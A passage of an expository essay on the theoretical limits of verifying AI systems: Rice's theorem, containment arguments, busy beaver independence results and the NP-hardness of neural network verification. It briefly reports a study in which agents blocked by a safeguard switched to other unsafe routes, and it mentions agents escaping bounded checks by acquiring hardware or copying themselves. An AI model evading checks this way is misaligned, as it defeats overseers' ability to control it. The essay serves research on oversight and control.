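# Can an overseer verify a system it cannot fully describe or simulate?

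## What it means to verify a system

Verifying a system means establishing that it has a stated property, such as never taking some forbidden action. The system can be a program, a circuit, a neural network or a physical machine. The overseer, or verifier, is the person, program or combination of the two that judges whether the system has the property. The specification is the exact statement of the property, including its assumptions about the system's inputs and surroundings. Verification is harder when the system is too large to describe, too slow to simulate or better at its work than the overseer, and an AI system can be all three.

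A system can still be verifiable despite these limits, as a small program illustrates. The program starts with a total of 0. At each step, it takes an integer from an outside source, doubles it, adds the result to the total, and prints the new total. It repeats this forever. The specification is that it never prints an odd number. Nobody can run the program to completion because it never ends, and nobody can list all its possible runs because the source may supply any integer at any step. But the specification can be proved in two lines. The total starts even, and adding an even number to an even number gives an even number, so every later total is even. Evenness is an invariant of the program, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

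MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) gives an example that works the same way. A robot starts at (0, 0) on an endless grid and moves one square in any diagonal direction at each step. Each move changes the sum of its coordinates by 0, 2 or −2, so the sum stays even and the robot never reaches (1, 0), whose coordinates have an odd sum.

Verifying a system is easy to confuse with describing, simulating, predicting or testing it. Describing the even-number program in full would mean describing its source as well, which might be a coin, a person or a billion lines of code. The proof doesn't require that description. Simulating the program means reproducing its steps, which never finishes. Predicting it means naming the total it will print at, say, the millionth step, and an overseer who knows nothing about the source cannot do that. Testing it means running it for a while and checking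 the output, but a million even totals do not by themselves rule out an odd one next. Verifying it means establishing a particular property for every possible run. The proof establishes that the totals are always even, but not whether they grow, repeat or stay at 0.

### Kinds of property

The property "never prints an odd number" is semantic, because it concerns what the program does. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines a property of a system as semantic if it depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, not on how the system's parameters encode that function. Two programs with the same behaviour therefore share all their semantic properties, even if their code differs. A syntactic property concerns the text or structure itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example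 of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Semantic properties are the ones that matter for safety, but Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding them. The even-number proof starts from the syntactic fact that the program doubles each integer before adding it, and derives the semantic fact that the program never prints an odd number.

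Safety and liveness divide properties in another way. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Their exact definitions turn on what a finite part of a run can show:

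- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P.

An odd total is a bad thing in this sense because it occurs at an identifiable step and nothing printed afterwards can undo it, so one finite run can refute the claim. No finite run can refute the property "at some point the program prints 100". If the source supplies zeros for ever, the program never prints 100, but an observer who stops watching after any finite time cannot rule out that 100 comes next. With a deadline, as in "prints 100 within the first thousand steps", it becomes a safety property, because an observer knows by the thousandth step whether it holds.

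Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is usually called correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and does eventually stop (liveness). This technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, and a program that does nothing satisfies many safety properties.

Researchers have applied this vocabulary to AI agents, systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) model an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a formula the sequence must satisfy. For example, a formula can require authentication before any access to data. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 properties, including safety and liveness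 properties, in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually".

### What a verifier promises and what it can see

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system's description. Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Both of these useless verifiers are also very fast. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable when the property ranges over an unbounded domain of inputs. Half of the argument rests on results about complexity and undecidability. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The other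 half is about evidence and depends heavily on what the verifier may examine.

Agarwal illustrates the second half with a system that has a single parameter, a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Given a number x between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The specification requires the system to output 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 passes and one with θ = 0.06 fails, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier whose queries all miss that interval cannot tell them apart. More generally, n queries leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and a passing threshold and a failing one can both lie inside it.

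This limit applies only to a verifier that can do nothing but query the system. A verifier that can read the parameter can compare θ with 0.05 directly. In this example, a verifier limited to queries can also succeed if it knows the form of the system and can choose its query after learning the required standard, because a single query at 0.05 decides every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. The difficulty remains when the verifier does not know the form of the system, because the outputs it has seen then place no constraint on the outputs it has not seen.

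Black-box access means seeing only a system's outputs on chosen inputs, and white-box access means being able to read its code and parameters. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also count the ability to inspect a network's internal signals and to train it further as white-box access. They use "outside-the-box" for information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as documentation and training data. Definitions of grey-box access vary. For Casper and colleagues it means a partial view of the internals, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to an investigator who has the prompts, logs and records of an agent's actions but not the model's weights. White-box access does not guarantee understanding, because an overseer may have all of a system's billion parameters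 without knowing which of them bear on the property in question.

### One output or every output

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know that a particular answer is right. Instance verification checks that one output, while system verification checks every output the system can produce in a stated domain.

The abstract of a US research grant on program checking, in the database Grantome, uses the example of two graphs, each a set of points with lines between some of them. The graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Finding the right relabelling can be difficult, because 1,000 points can be relabelled in 1,000 factorial ways. If the program supplies a relabelling, the overseer only has to compare the two graphs at each of 499,500 pairs of points. This check works even if the program is enormous, badly written or malicious, but it doesn't establish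 whether the program's next answer will be correct. If the program answers "not isomorphic", the overseer can't check the answer this way, because no relabelling comes with it. Another abstract on Grantome describes checkers that handle such cases by running the program on several related inputs, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for only the input being checked.

Instance checks can add up to a system guarantee if the checker examines every output before release and blocks any that fail. The combined system then never releases a wrong relabelling, although it may release nothing at all. This works well when each output stands alone, but less well for agents, whose actions can look acceptable one by one and do harm together. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carried out transactions with software tools. A safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings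 the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a safety violation, because they turned to other unsafe routes. These figures come from one study in a narrow domain and may not carry over, but in any domain, checking single actions can miss harm that comes from the plan as a whole.

### Neural networks and agent loops

A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers x and passes it through a series of layers. A basic layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers W, adds a second list b, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The whole layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). The entries of W and b are the network's parameters. Strictly, only the entries of W are weights, but people often use the word for both. Training adjusts the parameters, which usually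 stay fixed afterward. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number x, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A large network has the same structure, with billions of parameters.

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which mixes information between positions in a text. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes such a model as a fixed function that takes a window of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The number of possible windows is finite, so an overseer could in principle check them all. In practice there are too many, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens give a number of possible windows that is about 4,700 digits long.

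An agent puts this finite function inside a loop. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which the memory at first holds the task. A network reads the memory and selects the next action. If that action is to stop, the agent produces its output. Otherwise a network, possibly the same one, carries out the action, a simple tool writes the result into memory, and the cycle repeats. The loop itself does not fix how many times it runs or how much the memory comes to hold.

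A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single fixed transformer with finite numerical precision cannot do even arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, while for any Turing machine one can construct an agent of the kind above that reproduces it. Such agents are therefore Turing-complete as a class, meaning that they can compute everything Turing machines can. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) explains that the network serves as the finite set of rules and the external memory as the tape.

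What an agent can compute depends heavily on how its loop handles memory. Cui and colleagues show that an agent which keeps compressing its history into a short summary has only a constant amount of working space, however long it runs. An agent that appends new tokens to a moving queue has space proportional to its input. If the loop can run arbitrary Python code, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the network does. An overseer therefore needs to verify the network together with its loop, memory and tools, since the weights alone may reveal little about the agent.

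### Four ways to exceed an overseer

The common claim that an AI system is, or will be, "more capable" than its overseers can mean at least four different things.

The shortest program that reproduces a system can be longer than the shortest program that reproduces its overseer. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on verification from this difference in length alone. A faster computer does not remove the limit, because it comes from a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information a particular case contains.

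A system can also use more computation than its overseer, meaning more steps or more memory. The amount it uses has little to do with the length of its description. The even-number program runs for more steps than any overseer can, though it fits on a few lines. A stored table of a trillion random digits is very long and computes nothing.

A third relation is logical strength. A system that reasons from stronger axioms than the overseer's can prove statements that the overseer's axioms neither prove nor disprove. An overseer who does not accept the stronger axioms has no reason to accept those proofs.

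Finally, a system can be better than its overseer at finding a winning move, a proof or a flaw in a piece of software. It doesn't have to be larger to be more skilled, since a chess program small enough to fit on a phone can beat any grandmaster.

The outranking claim is that an overseer must be at least as complex or powerful as the system it verifies. On this view, a weaker overseer can trust a stronger system but can never establish that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita defends a strong version of the claim for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can compute anything a program can and rewrite itself without limit. In this version, only another such AI could audit the first, and it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

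## What undecidability rules out

The oldest limits on verification come from computability theory, and a faster computer does not remove them. They apply to an overseer who wants one procedure that works for every program, but not to one who needs to verify only a single program. Much of the confusion about AI and undecidability comes from mixing up these two cases.

### From halting to Rice's theorem

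The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

The standard proof, which appears in the Open Logic Project's *halting problem*, assumes that such an algorithm, H, exists and uses it to build a second program, G. G takes the text of any program M as its input, runs H to find out whether M stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if H outputs "stops", and it stops if H outputs "never stops". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about G. H is therefore wrong about G, so H cannot exist. Anyone can build a matching G for any real tool offered as a halting checker, and the tool must give either a wrong answer or no answer about whether that G stops on its own text.

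The limit carries over to safety through a program of two lines. Let T be any program and I any input:

```
run T on input I, with no connection to the outside world
perform the unsafe action
```

The first line can do no harm, because T is cut off from the world. The program reaches the second line, and so acts unsafely, exactly when T stops on I. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program ever acts unsafely. One could then find out whether T stops on I by running the verifier on these two lines. That would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

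In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the same for every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. The proof uses the same device:

1. Let N be a program that loops for ever on every input, and suppose N lacks the property. (If N has it, run the argument on the opposite property, since a procedure that decides one also decides the other.)
2. Pick a program Q that has the property.
3. For any T and I, write a program W that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then runs Q on whatever input W itself received.
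4. If T stops on I, W behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If T never stops on I, W behaves exactly like N and lacks it.
5. A procedure that decided the property for every such W would therefore decide whether T stops on I, which no procedure can do.

Rice's theorem covers even questions that look simple, such as whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. It does not cover syntactic questions, or questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. An overseer can find out whether a program acts unsafely on a given input within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

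The theorem also allows a verifier that is sound but incomplete. The proof assistant Coq accepts a program only if Coq's rules establish that the program stops. Every program it accepts does stop, but it also rejects some that would have stopped. Replies to *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* mentioned languages of this kind. That forum post took the theorem to mean that one agent can learn almost nothing reliable from another's source code.

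### Why running a system cannot confirm that it is safe

Half of the halting problem is easy, because if T stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. In the same way, an overseer who runs a system for long enough will see any violation it commits. Even with infinitely many inputs, the overseer can eventually find every violation by running the system on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on.

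A search for violations eventually finds one in any unsafe program, but no procedure can eventually return "safe" for every safe program and for no other. If one existed, an overseer could run it alongside the search. One of the two would always finish, so the overseer could decide whether any given program is safe, which no procedure can do.

Waiting a very long time doesn't help either. The busy beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with k states takes before stopping, among those that do stop when started on a blank tape. An overseer who knew BB(k) could tell whether any k-state machine started on a blank tape will stop by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that never will. But *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) explains why no algorithm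 computes BB(k) for every k, and why BB(k) grows faster than any computable function. BB(5) is 47,176,870. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a six-state machine that stops only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, so an overseer watching it would have good reason to think it never stops. Here 10↑↑8 alone is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below.

To prove that a machine never stops, the overseer needs a mathematical reason why it can't. Scott Aaronson notes in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* that no systematic method finds such reasons. Somebody has to notice, for example, that the doubling program's totals are always even.

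### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
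2. Containing the machine takes a procedure that blocks R(D) if it would harm humans and allows it otherwise.
3. No algorithm decides, for every R and D, whether R(D) harms humans. The proof is the two-line program above, with harm to humans as the unsafe action.
4. A superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives, and its language includes at least one operation that harms humans.
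5. Therefore no algorithm solves the containment problem.

The undecidability of harm is a theorem, but the definition of containment is open to dispute because it demands a procedure that is both sound and complete. A procedure that blocked every harmful run and a few harmless ones would fail the definition, though most overseers would be glad to have it. Alfonseca and colleagues are also wrong to infer that the procedure has to simulate R(D) because it must predict the harm without causing it. The proof about the doubling program covers every run without simulating any.

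They concede in their article that the halting theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that approximate methods can bring the error rate as close to zero as one likes, though never to zero. Neither concession appears in the preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The claim that the error rate can never reach zero is still too pessimistic about single programs, because a correct proof about one program rules out error. The Max Planck Society's press release had a blunter title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

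### Every program or a chosen one

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes its relevance, arguing that engineers want to know about the particular program they have written, not about arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

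The reply comes down to the order of two phrases. Rice's theorem establishes the first of these statements, and the pessimistic reading needs the second:

- For every verifier, there is a system that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is a system that every verifier fails to judge correctly.

The second statement is false for a trivial reason. For any given system, either a verifier that approves everything or one that rejects everything gives the right answer. An overseer doesn't know which one is right, but because one of them must be, undecidability is the wrong concept for a single system, and the relevant question is whether anyone can find a proof.

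The mix-up persists in recent work. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But if the integers fed to the doubling program come from a universal Turing machine, the combined system can carry out any computation and still never prints an odd number.

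No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, but for each fixed number of states some algorithm can, if only by looking up the answers in a table. Alfonseca and colleagues also observe this, and add that the algorithm's complexity must grow without limit as the number of states grows. In 2021 they counted about 40 five-state machines that nobody had settled. The bbchallenge Collaboration, an online group, has since settled all of them. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, it enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and decided whether each one halts, with a proof that Coq has checked.

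CSER also contends that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true, but there are small programs whose outcomes nobody can predict in practice, even though nobody designed them that way. One example is Antihydra, a six-state machine found in June 2024 in the study of BB(6). Whether it stops depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers.

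### Systems that run the code they are given

The premise that a superintelligent machine can run any program needs a separate answer. CSER's is that an AI could be "engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines". This has not described AI development well, because agents now routinely write and run code.

For such agents, fixing the system in advance does not solve the problem. Take a system U that runs whatever code it receives and performs the unsafe action if the code calls for it. U is easily shown to be unsafe on some inputs, because someone can send it code that calls for the action. It is harder to determine which inputs are safe to let in. U itself never changes, but its inputs can be any program, so the overseer still has to deal with the arbitrary programs that CSER wanted to exclude. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that no filter can admit exactly the harmless inputs.

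An overseer can still avoid having to answer this question by restricting U. In the proof, T runs in isolation and harms nobody, whatever T is, and the harm comes entirely from the operation that follows. If the part of U that runs code has no route to the unsafe action, U is safe on every input, and proving this doesn't require predicting what the code will do. If the action has legitimate uses and must stay available, a gate can check each attempt as it occurs, provided it can recognise unsafe ones. Alternatively, U can accept only code written in a restricted language, as Coq does.

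All of these designs reject or restrict some harmless code, and they require the overseer to verify the isolation, the gate or the language checker instead, any of which may have bugs. But these are particular programs, usually much smaller than the code that passes through them. The undecidability result applies fully only when arbitrary code controls the unsafe action and the overseer demands perfect prediction.

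### A single program that set theory cannot settle

Logic also limits what can be proved about a single program. Mathematicians generally work from a list of axioms called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). Yedidia and Aaronson describe a Turing machine Z that checks every possible proof in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Z runs for ever exactly when ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove that Z runs for ever, although nearly every mathematician believes that Z does.

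ZFC's consistency alone does not rule out a false proof that Z stops. Ruling one out needs a stronger assumption called omega-consistency, as the appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains. ZFC is omega-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, separately for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number lacks it. If Z runs for ever, ZFC can prove for each particular step that Z has not stopped by then, so a proof that Z stops at some step would violate omega-consistency.

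If Z is changed to perform the unsafe action instead of stopping, nobody can prove from the standard axioms that it is safe. Reading all its code or using a faster computer does not help.

Z can also be very small. Yedidia and Aaronson built a version with 7,910 states. It rests on a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, whose proof that the statement has the required strength remains unpublished. Proving that the machine runs for ever also required an assumption stronger than the consistency of ZFC. Aaronson's *Three announcements* reported that a smaller machine, soon produced by Stefan O'Rear, removed the need for the extra assumption. O'Rear had reduced the count to 748 within the year. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a reduction to 432 states in August 2025 and four more reductions between 11 and 21 October 2026, several of them made with the help of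 AI models. The smallest machine on its list, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states, and its complete description would fit into about 500 bytes. (The 192-state machine from November 2026 that theHigherGeometer (2026) describes does not lower this record, because it concerns a different set theory called New Foundations.) Since the proof of BB(5) needs only the standard axioms, the smallest n for which those axioms cannot determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

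What an overseer can prove depends on the axioms it accepts. If it adds the axiom that ZFC is consistent, it can prove that Z never stops. But the enlarged set of axioms has its own version of Z, and the overseer can't use those axioms to prove that this one never stops. As with verifiers, no sound list of axioms that a program can write out is enough to prove every safe program safe, but each safe program can be proved safe from some such list.

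Nobody would build Z by accident. An overseer is more likely to face a program whose behaviour depends on an open problem that may well have a proof. Yedidia and Aaronson also designed a machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. For ten years no overseer could have certified that this machine runs for ever. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude in November 2026, and that volunteers certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines. The proof implies that the machine never stops, so an overseer can now certify this without any change to the machine.

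### Building systems from verified parts

If no procedure can verify every system, an engineer can try to build only systems that are easy to verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI. It assumes a judge function that labels a model's output for a given input as acceptable or unacceptable, and it calls a model aligned if its output is acceptable for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But an engineer can start with a finite set of aligned components and combine them using a few operations that preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems.

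Most of the work is proving that the operations preserve the property. Two components that each reveal half of a password may both satisfy a rule against revealing passwords, but joining them breaks the rule.

The other half of the proposal is to make every system stop. A basic neural network always does, because its arithmetic takes a fixed number of steps. If its inputs are L bits long, an overseer could in principle use the judge to test all 2^L of them. It takes less computation to filter the outputs through the judge and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. Both methods need an output to judge, which a system with loops might never produce. A language model might never generate the token that ends its answer, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent loop around the capped model can still run forever, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the whole agent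 into a final state after a set number of steps.

They also say that guaranteed halting makes the other properties decidable, but this holds only if the limit on steps is fixed in advance. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs another program, T, for n steps, and acts unsafely if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input exactly when T never halts, which is undecidable. With a fixed limit of k steps, a program can read at most k symbols of its input, so the overseer has finitely many cases to check.

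*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) is the later version of the work, published in *Scientific Reports*. "Resolve" is a strong word because, according to the preprint, a decidable question may still be intractable, and a system that always halts may still be misaligned. The preprint suggests a limit of about 2^80 steps, far more than anyone could check one by one. Forced stopping is also a poor fit for a system that has to run for years. Its operators can restart it after each stop, but if it keeps its memory between runs, the repeated runs amount to a single computation that may never halt.

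### Does anyone need a guarantee for every finite machine?

Gumbau Mezquita objected to this proposal in June 2026 with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. Such a structure can record a complete run of a Turing machine M as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. A single logical sentence can require that the first row shows M's starting position, that every later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and that M has stopped in some row. A large enough finite grid satisfies this sentence if M stops, and no finite grid does if M never stops. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M runs for ever, so no algorithm can even list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

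Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not solve the verification problem. An overseer can check one fixed finite structure by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can certify safety across all finite structures. In his view, artificial general intelligence needs this wider guarantee because a system that modifies itself may turn into any finite configuration.

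The theorem is correct, but few overseers need the guarantee it rules out. A deployed system runs on hardware with a known amount of memory. Whether it is safe on any machine with at most n bits of memory is decidable in principle for every n, because such machines have finitely many configurations. Self-modification doesn't change that as long as the system stays on its hardware, since any rewritten version has to fit in the same memory. An agent that can rent more servers or copy itself elsewhere comes closer to the theorem's case of unbounded memory. Even then, an overseer could ask for a guarantee up to some enormous memory size, or verify that the agent cannot acquire more hardware.

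Some people want guarantees that hold for all sizes. A sorting program should work on lists of any length, and a network protocol with any number of computers. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single procedure that settles all claims of this kind, but we can still prove some of them. For example, every nonempty finite collection of different numbers has a smallest member. If we start with any number in the collection and keep moving to a smaller one, we eventually reach a number with none smaller, whatever the collection's finite size.

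Gumbau Mezquita's other objection about finite, halting machines is harder to answer. Checking even one fixed finite system can take more computation than anyone will ever have, and this limit applies to the hardware people use.

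## Why finite systems can still be too hard to check

A deployed neural network accepts only finitely many inputs, so an overseer could in principle decide any property of its outputs by testing every input, but there can be too many to test. Suppose a small controller reads 32-bit numbers and an overseer can test a trillion inputs per second. If the controller reads one number, testing every input takes about 4 milliseconds. With two numbers it takes 213 days, with three 2.5 billion years, and with five about 5 × 10^28 years. Even a computer a million times faster would not offset the time added by one more number. Image inputs are far more numerous, even when the images are tiny. The number of possible 28 × 28 greyscale images with 256 shades per pixel has 1,889 digits.

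### Transformers are Turing-complete only on paper

The claim that transformers are Turing-complete depends on idealised assumptions, so it doesn't conflict with the finiteness of deployed networks. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved in 2021 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its internal numbers have unlimited precision and it can produce outputs and read them back for any number of steps.

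A deployed transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer, and reads a window of limited length. Suppose it always picks the most probable next token and drops the oldest one when the window is full. Once the window is full, its contents determine everything that follows, and only finitely many contents are possible. If the model then runs for more steps than there are possible contents, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever, so whether it stops is decidable in principle.

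This argument does not cover agents with a growing external memory, but even verifying the network inside such an agent is hard.

### Finding a bad input is NP-complete

An overseer who can read the weights can do better than trying every input. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. Once the overseer fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear function. The overseer can then look for a bad input by linear programming, which means searching for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Algorithms can do this in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n on/off patterns. For 20 units that is at most about a million linear programs, which is manageable, while for 1,000 units the upper limit is a number with 302 digits.

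No known method avoids this growth on every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. The reachability problem is to decide whether some input within stated limits leads to an output within other stated limits, where both sets of limits are linear inequalities. If the second set describes bad outputs, a "yes" answer means that the network is unsafe. This problem is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence checkable in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

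Guy Katz and colleagues published the first proof for ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in it and repaired them. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". It turns the formula into a network with one input per variable, using 1 for true and 0 for false:

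- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). This gives 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The final output is the sum of the results for all the clauses.

If the formula has m clauses, the network outputs m exactly when every clause is true. An algorithm that could determine whether the network ever outputs m could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

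The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which can make a formula appear to have a solution when it has none. For example, no truth value satisfies both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x". But if x is 0.5, both clauses give 1 − ReLU(−0.5) = 1, and the output is 2, the same as for a satisfied formula. The construction therefore has to force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2017 version used a small tolerance for this and still let in some false solutions, an error that a later paper by Katz and colleagues corrected. One exact method uses two ReLU units to compute the distance between x and 1/2 and requires that distance to be 1/2.

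The other gap concerned membership in NP. Katz and colleagues took a bad input as the evidence and checked it by running the network. This works only if some bad input is short enough to write down, but a real number can have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLU units as evidence and check it by solving the corresponding linear program. This also supplies the missing step, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length. So if any bad input exists, a reasonably short one does too.

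The problem remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and a single output. It is also NP-complete when every weight and bias is limited to three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number.

NP-completeness also means that proving a network safe is probably harder than proving it unsafe. Anyone who finds a bad input can prove the network unsafe by showing that input to others, while a proof of safety has to show that no input is bad. If NP differs from its complementary class, coNP, as most researchers expect, then whatever proof format an overseer adopts, some safe networks will have no short proof of safety in that format.

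### Rounding and smooth activation functions

The results so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Quantised networks round heavily, storing weights and intermediate results as integers of a few bits to save memory and energy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying such a network bit for bit is PSPACE-hard when the specification concerns individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more.

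This extra hardness matters less for deployed networks. It depends on letting the number of bits grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description, which is possible because a phrase as short as "a billion bits" can specify a huge number. If every input has 8 bits, a bad input is short and the overseer can check it by running the network once, so the search for one is in NP.

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A smooth curve has no straight pieces, so fixing an on/off pattern no longer helps. Isac and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that the decidability of verifying such networks is equivalent to an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication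 and comparison, and he asked whether one still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function. So for sigmoid networks with exact real arithmetic, researchers did not know in 2023 whether any algorithm could verify them, even with unlimited time.

A deployed sigmoid network has finitely many inputs, so Tarski's problem does not affect it directly. Isac and colleagues also prove that the approximate version of the reachability problem, which tolerates a small error, is NP-complete. An overseer who accepts some imprecision therefore faces the same difficulty as with ReLU networks.

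### Networks with few inputs

The reduction from 3-SAT needs one network input for each variable in the formula, so it produces networks with many inputs. Perhaps networks with only a few inputs, like the five-input controller, are easy to check.

Networks with few inputs are easier to check. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along one flat boundary in the space of inputs. With five inputs, a thousand such boundaries divide the space into at most 8.3 trillion regions, far fewer than the 2^1,000 conceivable on/off patterns. The network is linear within each region, so the overseer can check the regions one at a time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a running time of roughly n^d steps for this enumeration, where n is the number of hidden units and d is the number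 of inputs. Each further hidden layer of the same width adds d to the exponent.

An overseer would much prefer an algorithm in which d affects the running time only through a multiplying factor, such as 2^d × n², which is 32 million steps for a thousand units and five inputs. Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists by proving that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Their proof starts from a puzzle about a graph whose points each have one of k colours. The task is to find k points, one of each colour, with a line between every two of them.

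Their network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Every point gets a number as its label, chosen so that each line has its own sum of labels. If the two red points have labels 1 and 2 and the two blue points have 4 and 8, for example, the possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, all different. The network then adds up two kinds of term:

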